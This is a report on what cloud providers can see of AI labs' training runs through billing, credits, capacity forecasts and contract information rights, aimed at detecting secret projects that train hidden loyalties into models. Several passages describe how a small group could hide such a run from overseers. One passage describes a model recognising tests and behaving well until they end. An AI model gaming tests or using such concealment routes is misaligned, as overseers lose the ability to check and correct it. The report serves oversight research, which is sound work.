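# What cloud providers can see of AI labs' training runs

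## Rented computing power and the question of secret projects

AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that develop frontier AI models. Most of the leading labs do at least part of this work on machines rented from cloud providers, which own or run data centres. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX all rent computing capacity to AI labs. A provider routinely learns things about its customer by sending the bills, planning the next delivery of chips, measuring how much power the machines draw and replacing parts that fail.

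*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI labs and regulators. A provider would help secure models against theft, keep records of how much computing power each customer uses, check what customers report, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. The proposal mainly concerns what a lab might fail to tell a government. A harder case is a training project that a few people hide from the rest of their own lab. The provider may be one of the few outsiders with any chance of noticing such a project, and that chance depends on what the provider can see.

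### Why labs need clusters, and why they rent them

Training a model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model does well on its training data. The chips that do the arithmetic are called accelerators, and include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. One accelerator would take far too long to train a frontier model, and the largest models do not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers divide the work. Each accelerator handles part of the model or the data, computes how the weights should change, and exchanges results with the others before the next step, in a cycle that repeats many thousands of times. On a slow network the chips would sit idle much of the time, so labs want a cluster, which is a group of accelerators joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job.

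A workload is any job run on rented machines. One kind is answering users' questions, called inference. Another is a training run, a single continuous job that produces or changes a model's weights. Training runs include both the months-long runs that create new models and short runs that alter existing ones.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia GPU. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the capacity available to OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024 and stood at about 760,000 H100 equivalents in late May 2026. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre whether or not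 a network joins them, so a site of that size is not necessarily one cluster.

Few young companies could have built data centres at this pace. Heim and colleagues say developers rent because building has a large upfront cost and because economies of scale favour companies that run many data centres for many customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to parent companies that own enormous amounts of hardware, but that hardware is also used for advertising and recommendation systems and, in Google's case, by outside customers.

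### Forms of arrangement

The most flexible way to rent computing power is pay-as-you-go, in which the customer pays for the hours it uses and doesn't commit to renting more. This suits small experiments better than frontier training, since no provider can afford to keep a hundred thousand accelerators idle in case a customer wants them. The nearest example at the frontier, though closer to a short lease, is the short-term capacity that Anthropic buys at a higher price when demand exceeds its long-term supply. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes these purchases, drawing on documents from the company's share offering.

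Most large deals are for reserved capacity, which the provider sets aside for one customer over a fixed term. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the provider TensorWave agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity on AMD chips for six years. Smaller companies also reserve capacity. CoreWeave's chief executive named the coding company Cursor and the image generator Midjourney among the company's new "reserved instance" customers (transcript in MarketBeat, 2026). Such contracts often contain a take-or-pay commitment, a promise to pay a minimum sum whether or not the customer uses the capacity. Some bind much more firmly than others. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, contrasts Anthropic's minimum commitments to Microsoft, Google and Amazon with its agreements with SpaceX, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice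 once an initial period ends in early 2027.

A lab can also receive computing capacity as part of an investment. The provider either invests money on condition that the lab spends much of it on the provider's cloud, or gives the lab cloud credits, which are prepaid computing, instead of cash. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, examined three partnerships, including Microsoft's with OpenAI, and found spending conditions of this kind.

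Some providers build a cluster for one customer. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's Project Rainier campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the campus held Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025. A customer of this size may rent whole machines as bare metal, without the provider's software layer between the customer and the hardware.

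Jointly run sites are harder to find in public documents. The closest example is Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment inside. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company began signing these leases around the end of September 2026 and expects the programme to take a growing share of its computing spending.

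Finally, a lab or its parent can own the site, as Meta does with Prometheus, until recently the largest site on Epoch AI's list. There is then no outside landlord to notice anything, though Meta also rents elsewhere. A lab that owns a site can also become a cloud provider to a competitor. SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), used the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own models, and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic.

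### Who supplies whom

Any list of suppliers is incomplete because companies disclose these contracts unevenly, so the table should be read as a minimum. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and counted eighteen relationships, of which only four appeared by name on both sides. Akamai has a large supply contract with Anthropic that Anthropic's prospectus does not mention. CoreWeave's contract with Anthropic appears in neither company's filings, only in CoreWeave's press releases and an investor presentation. Epoch AI infers much of what it knows about individual sites from satellite images and building permits.

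| AI lab | Outside suppliers | Own or parent company's sites | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave, TensorWave; SoftBank and G42 (planned sites) | Very little | Epoch AI; Epoch AI; Dina |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Akamai, Nscale, Fluidstack; Broadcom (leased equipment) | Very little; Anthropic Direct leases began in 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors; Epoch AI; Forlini |
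| Google DeepMind | SpaceX (rents to Google) | Google's fleet | Epoch AI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Google, Oracle, CoreWeave | Meta's fleet, including Prometheus | Epoch AI |
| SpaceXAI | Oracle, at least through 2024 | Colossus 2; Colossus 1 now rented to Anthropic | Epoch AI |

Providers also rent from one another. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the user of a CoreWeave site and an Nscale site in Portugal. The company that maintains the machines may therefore have no contract with their final user.

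The largest suppliers are not neutral either. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, shows that all three companies are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers, sales channels and competitors. At least one lab believes its providers can see something of value. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, and might use what they learn to compete with it.

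### Projects that a lab hides from itself

The concern about secret projects comes from work on how a small group might use AI to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, who can refuse, but that capable AI systems could do those people's work instead. One of the three dangers it describes is a secret loyalty, in which a model appears to serve its users and its developer but secretly advances the interests of a particular person or group. If governments and armies came to rely on such a model, that person or group would have power over them that nobody had agreed to.

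The paper gives two reasons why a problem inside a lab might go unnoticed. A capable model might recognise a test and behave well until the test ended. And as AI systems take over the research inside a lab, fewer employees help build each model, so fewer can spot something odd or object. The paper's main proposed safeguards are audits of the models, strong security against tampering, and arrangements that let more people know what a lab's systems can do and how the lab uses them. These checks work best when the lab cooperates. A group that controls what auditors and colleagues see can hide a model from them entirely, but it has less control over the cloud provider's measurements of electricity use.

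Such a group could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, with a small share of a large lab's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100 equivalents could carry out dozens of such training runs at the same time. If "dozens" means at least 24, each run would use about 4 per cent of that fleet or less, and under 2.5 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Plenty of other work would be running alongside it. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to research and training, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated that in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than to the final runs that produce released models.

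A GPT-4-sized model would not be at the frontier in late 2026, and a group building a new frontier model from scratch would need a much larger share of the computing power. But people with access to the lab's best existing model could instead copy its weights and retrain them for a different loyalty, which takes a small fraction of the computing power of the original run. They might even train the loyalty in during a run that the lab had approved, so there would be no separate job to find.

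A secret project is one that a few people inside a lab hide from its board, staff or overseers. Labs also routinely train models that the public has not heard of, and they have ordinary commercial reasons to keep quiet about them. These projects are merely unreleased, because the lab's leadership and overseers know about them. At Anthropic, for example, the overseers include the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally has the authority to elect and remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. A project that the leadership, the board and the trust had approved would be unreleased, even if most employees had never heard of it. The same project would be secret if the chief executive ran it and hid it from the board and the trust.

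A secret project and an ordinary one could use the rented machines in exactly the same way. The same customer would pay for both, and both might run the same code. They differ in who inside the lab knows about them, and a cloud provider has no routine way to learn that.

### Four levels of knowledge

A provider learns about a job from several sources. Usage data are its own records of what a customer rented, for how long and how heavily the customer used it. Telemetry consists of automatic measurements from the machines, such as power draw, temperature and network traffic. The provider also has an account team, the sales, planning and support staff who look after one customer, which hears about future needs and current problems. These sources are separate from customer content, which is the code, data and model weights that the customer stores or processes on the rented machines. Some customers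 add a further barrier called confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated during use so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

Suppose that a lab runs a job on 10,000 accelerators for three weeks. The provider may know that the job exists, but seeing busy machines may not be enough to tell, because a lab that has reserved a whole cluster can run many jobs on it at once, and the provider does not automatically see where one ends and the next begins. The provider may also know the job's scale, here about five million accelerator-hours, but if the lab spreads its work over several suppliers, each knows only the part on its own machines. It may know the kind of job, such as training rather than inference. And it may know the job's purpose, meaning what the model is for and on whose behalf the lab is training it.

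Heim and colleagues judged that cloud providers could probably work out a workload's type and how much computing power it used from billing information and basic technical data, which they can largely access already. They judged that providers could not learn finer details, such as what sort of training data a customer used or whether it ran a particular safety test, without the customer's code and data. These judgements concern capabilities that providers could develop, and do not establish that any provider routinely classifies its customers' jobs.

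Purpose is the level that matters most for a secret project, and the hardest for a provider to see. Code and training data might reveal that somebody was teaching a model to favour one person, but they would not show whether the board had approved the work, because the provider has no access to the lab's minutes or to what its directors know.

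## Minimum payments, credits and capacity forecasts

A cloud provider that can't read a lab's code still knows how much the lab pays, what the payment covers and what the lab has ordered for next year. How much this reveals about the lab's work depends on the payment terms. Anthropic's terms are the best documented because it published a prospectus on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public, and amended it several times in November. Outsiders rely mostly on announcements and news reports for OpenAI's terms.

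### Anthropic's minimum payments

Anthropic must pay Microsoft, Google and Amazon minimum amounts "regardless of actual usage", according to the October prospectus, quoted by Zinner. The minimums were then $44.9 billion for Microsoft, about $114.5 billion for Google and $110.0 billion for Amazon. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic raised the Google minimum to about $121.3 billion on November 2. The other two did not change, so the combined minimum rose from $269.4 billion to $276.2 billion in a week.

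Anthropic can spend more than the Google and Amazon minimums, but if it spends less it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. If it bought only $100 billion of capacity from Google by July 2033, for example, it would owe roughly another $21 billion. Anthropic remains bound by all three contracts even if it needs less capacity than expected. It can end a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to put things right, although it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

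The SpaceX agreements are much easier to leave because they have a 90-day notice clause. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity over terms that run into 2029, but Cape Fear Advisors calculated that it could leave one agreement by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which it expects in December 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) spreads the minimum payments to Microsoft, Google and Amazon evenly over their terms, which gives roughly $34 billion a year for the three combined. SpaceX may therefore soon receive more than all three together, but with far less assurance of keeping Anthropic as a customer.

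| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic wants less | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Owes the minimum, except for capacity Microsoft has not delivered | Zinner; Sean |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion (October 26), raised to $121.3 billion (November 2) | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the difference | Zinner; Rijo; Sean |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Pays the difference | Zinner; Sean |
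| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 | Zinner; Cape Fear Advisors |

Press totals often add the two kinds of promise together. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic had pledged at least $389.9 billion to these four suppliers. That figure is the sum of October's three minimums and the full SpaceX amount, but Anthropic would not pay most of the SpaceX amount if either side cancelled early.

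The four contracts are only part of what Anthropic has promised to spend. The October prospectus left the total blank. Anthropic put it at about $895.4 billion on November 2, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and at $900.9 billion on November 10, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic may never have to pay some of this. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of the November 2 total either depends on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money to build, or comes under contracts that already allow termination.

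### Financing that depends on capacity

Amazon finances Anthropic as well as supplying it. Under an agreement from April 2026, Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of non-voting shares and promised up to $15 billion more. The additional money becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets capacity milestones under the companies' commercial agreements. Amazon and Anthropic must therefore agree on what counts towards a milestone and track it.

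Outsiders can't tell what the milestones count, because Anthropic blacked out the capacity units in the published contract, as Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon would learn more about Anthropic's plans if the milestones count capacity ordered for later years, but nothing new if they count capacity it has already delivered. Even a milestone based on use would need only a total, with no breakdown by project.

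Google needs Anthropic's revenue figures to apply the terms of its financing. Anthropic can request up to $20 billion from Google until December 2030, but the conditions include targets for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can postpone the part of the funding tied to those targets. A provider that has a customer's revenue figures as well as its own rental records can check whether the customer's rented capacity is growing faster than its revenue. In Anthropic's case this wouldn't tell Google much, because capacity would be expected to outgrow revenue at a lab investing heavily in new models.

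Broadcom leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of cash for the quarterly rent. Like cloud credits, the notes can pay only for what the lender supplies, and the lender always knows how much of the credit the borrower has used. But the rent depends on what equipment Anthropic holds, not on how heavily Anthropic uses it.

### OpenAI's credits and its $250 billion commitment

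Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2023 it agreed to invest a further sum, which news outlets widely reported as $10 billion. The FTC staff report gives a total of $13.75 billion since 2019, including Microsoft's share of a funding round in October 2024.

The companies have not published how much of this came as credits. Semafor, a news outlet, reported in November 2023 that a significant portion of the $10 billion was cloud computing instead of cash, and that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the total by then. The FTC staff collected publicly reported figures for how much labs had promised to spend with their investors. The staff listed at least $4 billion for Anthropic's commitment to Amazon, at least $3 billion for its commitment to Google, and only "Billions" for OpenAI's commitment to Microsoft.

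Providers had their own reasons to tie investment to computing. In internal documents that FTC staff read, one provider listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. It also noted that it could resell the machines, or use them itself, if the lab ran out of money. The labs could spend the committed funds on training, fine-tuning, storage or answering users' questions, so a provider could know exactly how much a lab had committed to spend without knowing which of these the money would go to.

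In the early years of the partnership, Microsoft could see almost all of OpenAI's demand. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and in 2023 the companies confirmed that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would run all of OpenAI's workloads, including research. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. Their announcement did not include a payment schedule or what OpenAI would owe if it used less than that amount, so it isn't clear how closely the commitment resembles Anthropic's minimums.

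In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors examined an OpenAI income statement with $34 billion of costs and found that close to half had gone to Microsoft.

### What a provider can learn from a bill

If the provider charges $2 per accelerator-hour, a round number chosen for illustration, the earlier example of a job that runs on 10,000 accelerators for three weeks costs about $10 million. If the lab's other work occupies 60,000 accelerators throughout a 30-day month, that work costs about $86 million at the same price.

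If the provider charges by the hour, the month's bill rises from $86 million to $96 million. The hourly records behind the bill show 10,000 accelerators starting on one day and stopping three weeks later, so the provider can see the timing and size of the extra work without looking at anything on the machines. It can't tell whether the work was one training run or fifty small experiments. If the lab stopped another job of the same size to make room, the bill would not change.

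Credits give the provider much the same information if it charges them at an hourly rate, since the balance falls by $96 million instead of $86 million. The provider also learns how soon the customer will need more. A lab with $1 billion of credits that uses $86 million a month will run out in a little under a year, and will have to raise money or negotiate a new contract before then. A sudden fall in the balance might well correspond to a single training run at a young lab with only a few projects, but a provider would have trouble matching it to any one project at a lab with hundreds.

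A take-or-pay contract can remove even this signal. Suppose the lab has reserved 100,000 accelerators at the same price and must pay for all of them. It owes $144 million for the month whether it runs the extra job, runs something else, or leaves 40,000 accelerators idle. The provider can't tell from the bill which of these happened, though it may still have usage data from the machines.

A flat bill also weakens a check inside the lab. If a small group rented machines by the hour, somebody in the finance department could question the $10 million charge. If the group instead uses capacity the lab has already paid for, the project adds nothing to any invoice. It does take machine time from other teams, so unless the lab carefully tracks who uses what, the colleagues most likely to notice would be those waiting for accelerators.

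Anthropic's contracts probably combine these forms of payment. Google and Amazon have to keep a running total of Anthropic's spending to work out whether it owes the difference at the end. That total might consist of hourly charges, which vary with use, or of fees for reserved capacity, which don't. Anthropic has not published the proportions.

A provider can learn more about a lab's current needs from its short-term purchases. In the third quarter of 2026, these made up $5.0 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure, despite their higher price. A customer that pays extra for immediate delivery presumably has work waiting, but the provider still has to guess whether that work is a new training run or serving a rush of paying users.

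Outsiders can sometimes detect a payment of this size too. SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" accounted for $5,028 million of its revenue in the same quarter, and Bloomberg reported that this customer is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that the sum nearly matches Anthropic's short-term spending, but cautioned that neither company's filing links the two figures.

An invoice may not separate research from serving customers either. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development, and estimates that less than a third went to serving Claude's customers. A provider that rented Anthropic one large block of machines for both purposes would not see this split in its own accounts, and would have to infer it from telemetry or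 ask Anthropic.

### Forecasting capacity years ahead

A provider can't deliver a large cluster at short notice unless it has one free. A new cluster needs a site, permits, electricity, cooling and networking equipment as well as chips, so a lab has to discuss its needs long before it uses the machines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will produce. It could lose customers to competitors if it arranges too little, and it might not earn enough to pay its suppliers if it arranges too much. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

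Planning this cautiously can leave a lab short of computing capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) described paying Anthropic customers running into usage limits and outages because demand had outgrown the company's servers. A lab in this position goes back to its suppliers with a larger forecast or an urgent request, and the suppliers learn that its earlier estimate was too low.

A useful forecast has to cover how much power the lab needs, roughly where and by when. It must eventually specify the chips too, but not always at the start. Through Anthropic Direct, for example, Anthropic secures space in partners' buildings early and delays committing to accelerators "until our specific compute needs are more certain". A partner that provides the building may therefore know how much Anthropic intends to grow before anyone has decided which chips to install.

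Anthropic has committed to buy additional TPU capacity from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on the price, how much capacity arrives and how it is deployed. Google therefore has early notice that a competitor plans to use a great many TPUs at the end of the decade, even though the exact amount is uncertain.

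Public investors see a less detailed version of the same timetable. EconoTimes reported that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 30, 2026, that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, and that nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. Each supplier sees only its own share, but in much more detail, because it has to know which machines to deliver to which site.

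The layout of an order may also indicate what the lab plans to run, since large training runs need fast networks, while a lab can serve users from many separate sites. FTC staff found that companies in at least one partnership had discussed the networking needed between data centres. A request for such networking makes large jobs across several sites more likely, but it is far from proof of a planned training run, since serving users can also involve moving a lot of data.

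Providers value this information. The FTC staff listed labs' infrastructure needs among the things providers learn through their partnerships, and one provider called this sort of knowledge a "crystal ball". One reason may be that a leading lab's requirements suggest what other customers will later want, so a provider that hears about them first can design its next data centres accordingly.

The forecasts are often wrong, though, both because labs misjudge demand and because suppliers miss deadlines. Microsoft told investors in late October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, as Sean noted. Anthropic's $34.9 billion contract with the provider Lambda depended on Lambda securing a lease for its facility. Lambda missed the deadline, and by November 19 Anthropic had the right to terminate, according to the analyst Patience. Because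 plans change this often, a provider has little reason to be suspicious of a lab that uses more or less capacity than it forecast.

### Anthropic's warning about its suppliers

Anthropic warned that its largest suppliers might use what they learn about it, including its computing requirements, to compete with it. That warning also covers these forecasts. Forlini reported that Anthropic also warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs first.

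Companies use this part of a prospectus to list things that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. The warning is therefore not evidence that any supplier has misused Anthropic's forecasts.

After reading the companies' internal documents, the FTC staff had a similar concern that providers might use sensitive technical and business information from the partnerships to develop competing products. They were concerned about the models themselves as well as capacity, and some providers had contractual access to the models. The study covered the partnerships as they stood in September 2024, and the sums are much larger now. Anthropic's publicly reported commitment to Amazon was at least $4 billion when the FTC published the study in January 2025 and is now at least $110 billion.

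A lab's capacity forecast would be much more useful to a competitor than to an overseer looking for a secret project. Google might change its own plans if it knew how many TPUs Anthropic wanted in 2028. The overseer would learn less because the forecast comes from the lab's official planners, who may not know about the project and may have settled on the number years before the project began.

### What reaches the account team

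The account team probably knows more about the lab as a customer than anyone else at the provider. It knows roughly what the lab has spent and reserved, what is due to arrive next and where the lab wants more. Under a contract like Microsoft's with Anthropic, somebody also has to track late deliveries, because Anthropic can cancel them. If a lab urgently wants a large cluster by a certain date, the team may guess that a big training run or a product launch is coming. The lab's staff may also tell the team directly, so that the machines arrive on time.

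Individual projects are hard to pick out at this scale. The $10 million job in the example would be about 0.06 per cent of Anthropic's average annual minimum payment to Google, which is $16.5 billion. If the people behind the job used machines that the lab had already reserved, they would not need to place an order or negotiate a delivery date.

They would be more exposed if they needed capacity that the lab did not have. Someone would have to order it, and the account team would probably raise the order with its usual contacts in the lab's planning and finance teams. If those contacts had never heard of the order, they might start asking questions inside the lab. A chief executive who was running the project could avoid this by adding the machines to an ordinary expansion. The account team would then see only a somewhat larger order from a customer whose orders were already growing.

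## Contract rights to a lab's information and methods

A provider that has also invested in a lab may have a contractual right to information from the lab, so it doesn't have to infer everything from bills and orders. Few of these contracts are public. The broadest account of them comes from FTC staff, who could demand unpublished documents from the companies.

### How the FTC studied the partnerships

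In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions for a study even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. Each company had to supply its agreements, including any side letters, and describe how far it could influence its partner. It also had to list any board seats or other oversight rights, and the subjects, dates and participants of regular meetings. The companies supplied material until September 2024.

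The staff therefore read contracts and internal documents that outsiders had only heard about, but they had to protect the companies' trade secrets, so they blacked out many passages and usually left out which company a finding concerned. Many findings apply to "at least one" partnership, so a provider that received weekly revenue figures may not be the one that received advance notice of decisions. Readers can't reconstruct a typical contract from the study, or tell exactly what Google could learn about Anthropic.

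Staff also cautioned against applying the findings to partnerships they had not studied. They did not look at CoreWeave, Oracle or SpaceX, or at Microsoft's more recent dealings with Anthropic. A company that only rents out machines may have no right to information beyond what it needs to deliver and charge for them.

### Access to models and methods

According to internal documents that FTC staff read, the partnerships would give providers direct access to the newest models' specifications, the labs' development methods, and their processes for testing and deploying models. A specification describes what a piece of software should do. The staff's example was OpenAI's published document on how its models ought to behave. A provider with a specification would know what the lab officially wanted from a model, which is part of what earlier sections called the model's purpose. But a group training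 a secret loyalty into the model would presumably leave that loyalty out of the specification.

In more than one partnership, the provider had access to some of the lab's core technology. Staff counted models, training methods and source code as core technology. In some cases the provider could also test or sell this technology. At least one provider could use the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Early in one partnership, a provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two companies might share. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The list was of possible collaborations, so it does not show that the lab ever shared those insights.

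The providers mostly wanted to learn how to build models. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" to becoming a serious developer. Another wrote that working with a lab would teach it the "art" of refining such models more quickly than waiting for its own to mature. A provider can learn this without finding out what the lab is currently training. A document about a training method might describe a run that ended months ago, and the lab may since have used the method in hundreds of runs the provider doesn't know about.

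Providers do need to know about some models before the public does. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud at parity with those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first. The provider would need some warning to get the model ready for customers. This applies only to models the lab intends to sell, not to one that a small group wanted to keep for itself.

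### Notice, consultation and regular reports

At least one partnership allowed the provider's senior executives to consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. Staff did not publish a definition of an important decision. A plan to build the lab's next flagship model might well qualify, but a three-week job on 10,000 accelerators probably would not if the lab runs many such jobs. Staff also said that some providers had used these rights more than others.

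Providers received financial information more regularly. One could see how many customers used its partner's API, which other companies use to build the lab's models into their own software. It also viewed weekly revenue trends. At least one contract explicitly required the lab to share financial and performance data. Providers that resell models through their own platforms can also see how heavily customers use each one. None of these figures would reveal a hidden training run, because a model has no customers and brings in no revenue until the lab releases it.

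A board seat might also give a cloud provider information about a lab. Microsoft held an observer seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Observers can generally attend meetings but not vote. When Microsoft gave up the seat, a spokesperson said Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI, partly through "regular stakeholder meetings". The two companies were more closely linked earlier, when the investor Reid Hoffman sat on both boards for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic.

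A board observer learns roughly what the directors learn. Through an observer, a provider could learn a great deal about an unreleased project that the board had discussed. It would learn little about a project that the chief executive was hiding from the board, since the observer would see the same incomplete presentations as the directors.

The information may also be split between people inside the provider who have no reason to speak to each other. An investment manager, for example, might receive notice of the lab's plans while a data-centre engineer sees which machines are busy. FTC staff wrote in a blog post published with the study that they did not know how the providers shared information between their AI developers, investment divisions and cloud teams.

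Staff worried about the opposite problem, too much sharing inside the provider. Where the study raised the concern about competing products, they quoted a company document describing the risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. Two of the FTC's five commissioners disagreed with this part of the study. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) dissented from the whole section on possible consequences, which included the warning about sensitive information. Andrew Ferguson joined her statement and also wrote his own, and she said she shared the concerns he raised in it.

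Holyoak did not dispute that the contracts contained information rights. She supported publication because the study described the partnerships in more detail than the public had seen before, and she did not set out her objections to the section on consequences one by one. The disagreement therefore has little bearing on what providers can find out, and matters more for whether they are likely to misuse it. On that question, the staff wrote that a proper analysis of competition would need evidence from companies outside the study.

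### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI

Microsoft's rights are the easiest to follow because Microsoft and OpenAI have announced several versions of them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the broadest claim in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. He said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, computing power and data to do so.

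Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024) later described narrower rights, citing people familiar with the deal. By their account, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's products once they launched, but not to its most secret research projects or to experiments far from becoming products. These accounts may be compatible, since rights to a launched model could be enough to continue developing it. But under the narrower version, OpenAI could have trained a model for internal use without giving Microsoft any right to see it.

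The companies changed Microsoft's rights in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032, and that its rights to "research IP" (intellectual property) would last through 2030 or until a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. AGI is a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across most kinds of work.

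The announcement defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", including, for example, "models intended for internal deployment or research only". Apart from such models, research IP did not include model architecture, weights, the code for running or fine-tuning models, or data-centre technology. Microsoft kept its rights to these separately.

It is unclear how these categories fit together, because an internal model is not much use without its weights. The most natural reading is that an internal model counts as research IP as a whole, while the longer-lasting rights cover the weights and architecture of other models. If so, Microsoft gained a right that could cover a model OpenAI never planned to release. A secret project would probably produce that kind of model, so this term comes closer than any other published term to covering a secret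 project.

Even so, a right to use a model does not necessarily include a right to be told about it. Microsoft's licence permits it to use OpenAI's technology. The licence may also require OpenAI to hand over particular files or documents, but the October announcement did not describe any such duty, or any requirement to give Microsoft an up-to-date and complete list of OpenAI's internal models. If a few people at OpenAI trained a model secretly, Microsoft might be entitled to use it without knowing that it existed.

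The terms have since changed again. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that the October terms still applied. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can now license the same technology to others. The amendment does not reduce what Microsoft can see, and it could eventually increase the number of companies that know OpenAI's technology well.

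| Date | Rights to models and products | Rights to research | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024, as described by people familiar with the deal | Products that have launched | None for secret or early research | Semafor |
| October 2025 | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2030 or until experts verify AGI, whichever comes first | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Exclusive licence unchanged | October terms unchanged | Microsoft |
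| April 2026 | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 | Not mentioned | OpenAI |

The April announcement did not mention research IP. The October terms may still apply, or the companies may have changed or dropped them. Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether it reaches AGI. The companies did not say whether AGI would still end Microsoft's access to research methods.

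Microsoft and OpenAI revised their terms in April for at least the third time since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). They do not appear to have announced another amendment since, but anyone relying on these rights for oversight should expect more. The companies negotiate the terms for commercial reasons, and either could trade away an information right that an outside overseer depends on.

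### When practice differs from the contract

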